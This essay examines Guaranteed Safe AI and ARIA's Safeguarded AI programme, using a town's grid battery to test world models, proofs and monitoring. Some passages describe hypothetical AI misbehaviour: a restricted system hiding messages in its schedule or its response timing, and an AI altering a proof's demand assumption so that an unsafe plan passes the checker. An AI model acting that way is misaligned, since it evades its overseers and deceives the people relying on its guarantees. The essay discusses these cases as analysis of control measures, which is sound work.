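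With two outcomes, the set is equivalent to a single probability range, like those in the handover models. If the engineers know nothing about demand, they can include every possible distribution, but one of these makes high demand certain. In that worst case, even the careful plan of keeping the battery charged has a 10% chance of failure, so the verifier rejects it. A set with only one distribution is an ordinary probability estimate. The engineers have to decide how large to make the set, and their decision can determine which plans pass.

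Some events will be missing from every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, over-approximating these effects where possible, but they accept that the model may be wrong. If the probability that it is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

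Under this formula, if ε is one in a thousand and the AI system acts every half hour, the guarantee is about 95% after a day but practically zero after a year. Keeping it at 95% for a year would require an ε of about three in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 58 years of error-free operation in one town, or a year in each of 58 similar towns. The formula overstates the risk, since not every error in the model leads to an overload. But engineers cannot get ε from the world model, because ε measures how often that model is wrong.

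### The objection that no adequate model exists

Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) to reply to the main critics. One of them, Andrew Dickson, argues that a proof can only apply to a simplified and uncertain model of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its onboard software had no internal design errors, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed.

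World models are least accurate for the dangers that worry people most. A model would have to capture human bodies to predict whether a new virus is deadly, and millions of minds to predict whether a false story will spread. The systems that Dalrymple and colleagues would like to verify include a machine that makes DNA and a medical adviser. The world model for the medical adviser is "a model of the human body", and nobody has one that is nearly detailed enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology needed for one such proposal to a thousand years of progress.

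In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds adds that supporters cite well-understood, closed settings when they argue that the approach is feasible, but call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. This is the most damaging form of the objection, because a proof about a battery does little to protect anyone from an AI system that can also send messages to the battery's owner.

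Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption. However, they propose to prove that AI systems are safe, and a proof that rests on a false assumption doesn't show this, even if the assumption is written down.

They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. But that understanding might exist only in a form no human can check. And an attacker needs to understand the world only well enough to find one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to rule out every such plan.

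### Testing the replies on the town's battery

Ammann also gives more specific replies, and accepts that the approach suits some problems better than others. Electricity grids are good candidates, but chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do are not. The town's battery should therefore be a favourable test.

One reply is to restrict the task. If the AI system can only charge or discharge the battery, the model must include the battery, the line and the town's total demand, but can leave out what residents are thinking. Suppose each home has a 10% chance of running a three-kilowatt appliance at a given moment. If each home's use is independent of the others', about 1,000 appliances will be on, with a standard deviation of 30. The line would overload only if more than 1,333 were on at once, which would practically never happen.

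Human choices matter again when people act together. If a cheap rate begins at seven o'clock and 1,500 households switch on their heaters, demand reaches 4.5 megawatts. The AI system could cause this if its task included setting prices. Preventing it from setting prices removes that danger, but also rules out one of the more useful things it could do.

A restricted system might still influence the people who read its output. If it chooses whether the battery charges, discharges or waits in each of 48 half-hours, its schedule can carry up to 76 bits of information, enough for a short hidden message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. For the battery, this could be the cheapest safe schedule, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The AI system can then only give that schedule or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. A reader of the post pointed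 out that the system could also send information through how long it takes to answer, so the engineers would have to keep the response time constant as well.

Another reply is that a world model doesn't have to predict demand exactly if it can set a conservative upper limit on it. Without any assumption about people, that limit is 30 megawatts, because all 10,000 homes might switch on an appliance at once, and the battery could not prevent an overload at that level. If the limit is five megawatts, a charged battery is just enough. If the battery stores two megawatt-hours, it lasts two hours, so the proof also needs a limit on how long high demand continues. Both limits are assumptions about households, and relying on them requires the town to keep energy in reserve that it could have sold.

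Ammann applies the same idea to biology. To show that a virus can't infect people, scientists could check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and reject every sequence for which they couldn't rule this out. This would also block some useful gene therapies. The check is much more manageable than simulating a whole body, but it would still need reliable predictions of how proteins interact. It also covers only infection, while the specification that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for DNA machines covers toxic chemicals too.

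Simple models can work surprisingly well. Ammann describes Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot could then beat beginners, though not advanced players. However, the simulation had no proven limit on its error, which matters little in table tennis because misjudging a bounce only loses a point.

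AI could also help build the models. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of a model and suggest cases that its builders have missed, while human experts check the result. For the battery, an assistant could turn network plans and meter readings into equations, and ask what happens if every electric heater responds to the same price change. If the town has never had such a tariff, the old readings don't contain the answer, and somebody would have to run a trial with real households or choose a cautious limit.

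The last reply is to monitor whether the model still fits the world. Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup system to take over when it doesn't. In the arrangement Ammann describes, the verifier only has to check a short way ahead. The advanced controller may take any action that still leaves a simpler backup controller able to return the system to safety. In SARA shield, a stored braking movement serves as the backup for the robot arm.

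This reply is the most convincing one for the battery, because engineers can measure the load on the line directly. A guarantee that depends on an assumption needs monitoring, so Hatfield-Dodds, who supports monitoring, is too harsh in commenting that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. If the monitor reads the meters only every half hour, though, a price change could overload the line long before the next reading.

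The backup controller also needs something to do when the battery is empty. It could disconnect some homes, but someone in one of them might depend on a ventilator. A specification that covers only the power line would still be met if that person lost power. People have to decide whose power may be cut and how great a risk of overload is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues say such limits should ideally come from collective deliberation.

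### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and first directed by Dalrymple. ARIA earlier described the programme's aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

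In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's tools, and put the money into the tools instead. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, also concludes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. There is good evidence that proofs help with cybersecurity. In an earlier American programme, formally proven software components withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board.

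An archived funding call invited proposals for using gatekeepers in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Ammann still lists energy among later applications, once the tools are ready. By early December 2026, ARIA's page for *Safeguarded AI* was inviting teams to build secure software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack each finished component.

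Much of the work so far is mathematical. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research on probability, languages for describing world models and ways to certify AI controllers. Some of these projects have finished and others are still active. The theory teams are meant to produce a common language for models, specifications and proofs. In May 2026, Ammann still described this language and the wider toolkit as goals. The programme ends in late 2027.

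The move to cybersecurity is sensible, but it avoids the hardest part of the original problem. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids, which now use the internet to send signals that once had their own wires. Such a firewall could stop an attacker from taking control of the town's battery, but it would not help predict how many households will switch on their heaters at seven o'clock.

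### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of specialised work. That has changed quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

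People don't have to trust the AI system that writes such a proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check that each step follows from the last. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore see no need for people to understand the proof, as long as they understand the checker.

Proofs that can be produced quickly could also help engineers choose their assumptions. For the town's battery, they could repeat the proof with demand limits of 4.6, 4.8 and 5 megawatts to find how much stored energy each limit requires. They could prove safety separately for winter and summer, or repeat the proof whenever the tariff changes. When each proof took months, they would probably have chosen one limit and kept it.

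But no number of proofs can establish that the town will stay below five megawatts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications, models and assumptions become the bottleneck. They work for a verification company that sells help with this, but Ammann reaches the same conclusion in the plan for the programme. Software is the easiest case because engineers can often list its possible inputs, as they can for a disk driver.

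Dalrymple expects proof checkers to be harder for AI systems to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case. This holds only if the AI system can't change the assumptions. If it could, it might assume that demand never exceeds four megawatts, and then prove the line safe with an empty battery. The checker would accept the proof even if the town had drawn 4.5 megawatts the week before. Engineers would catch the mistake only by comparing the assumption with the meter readings.
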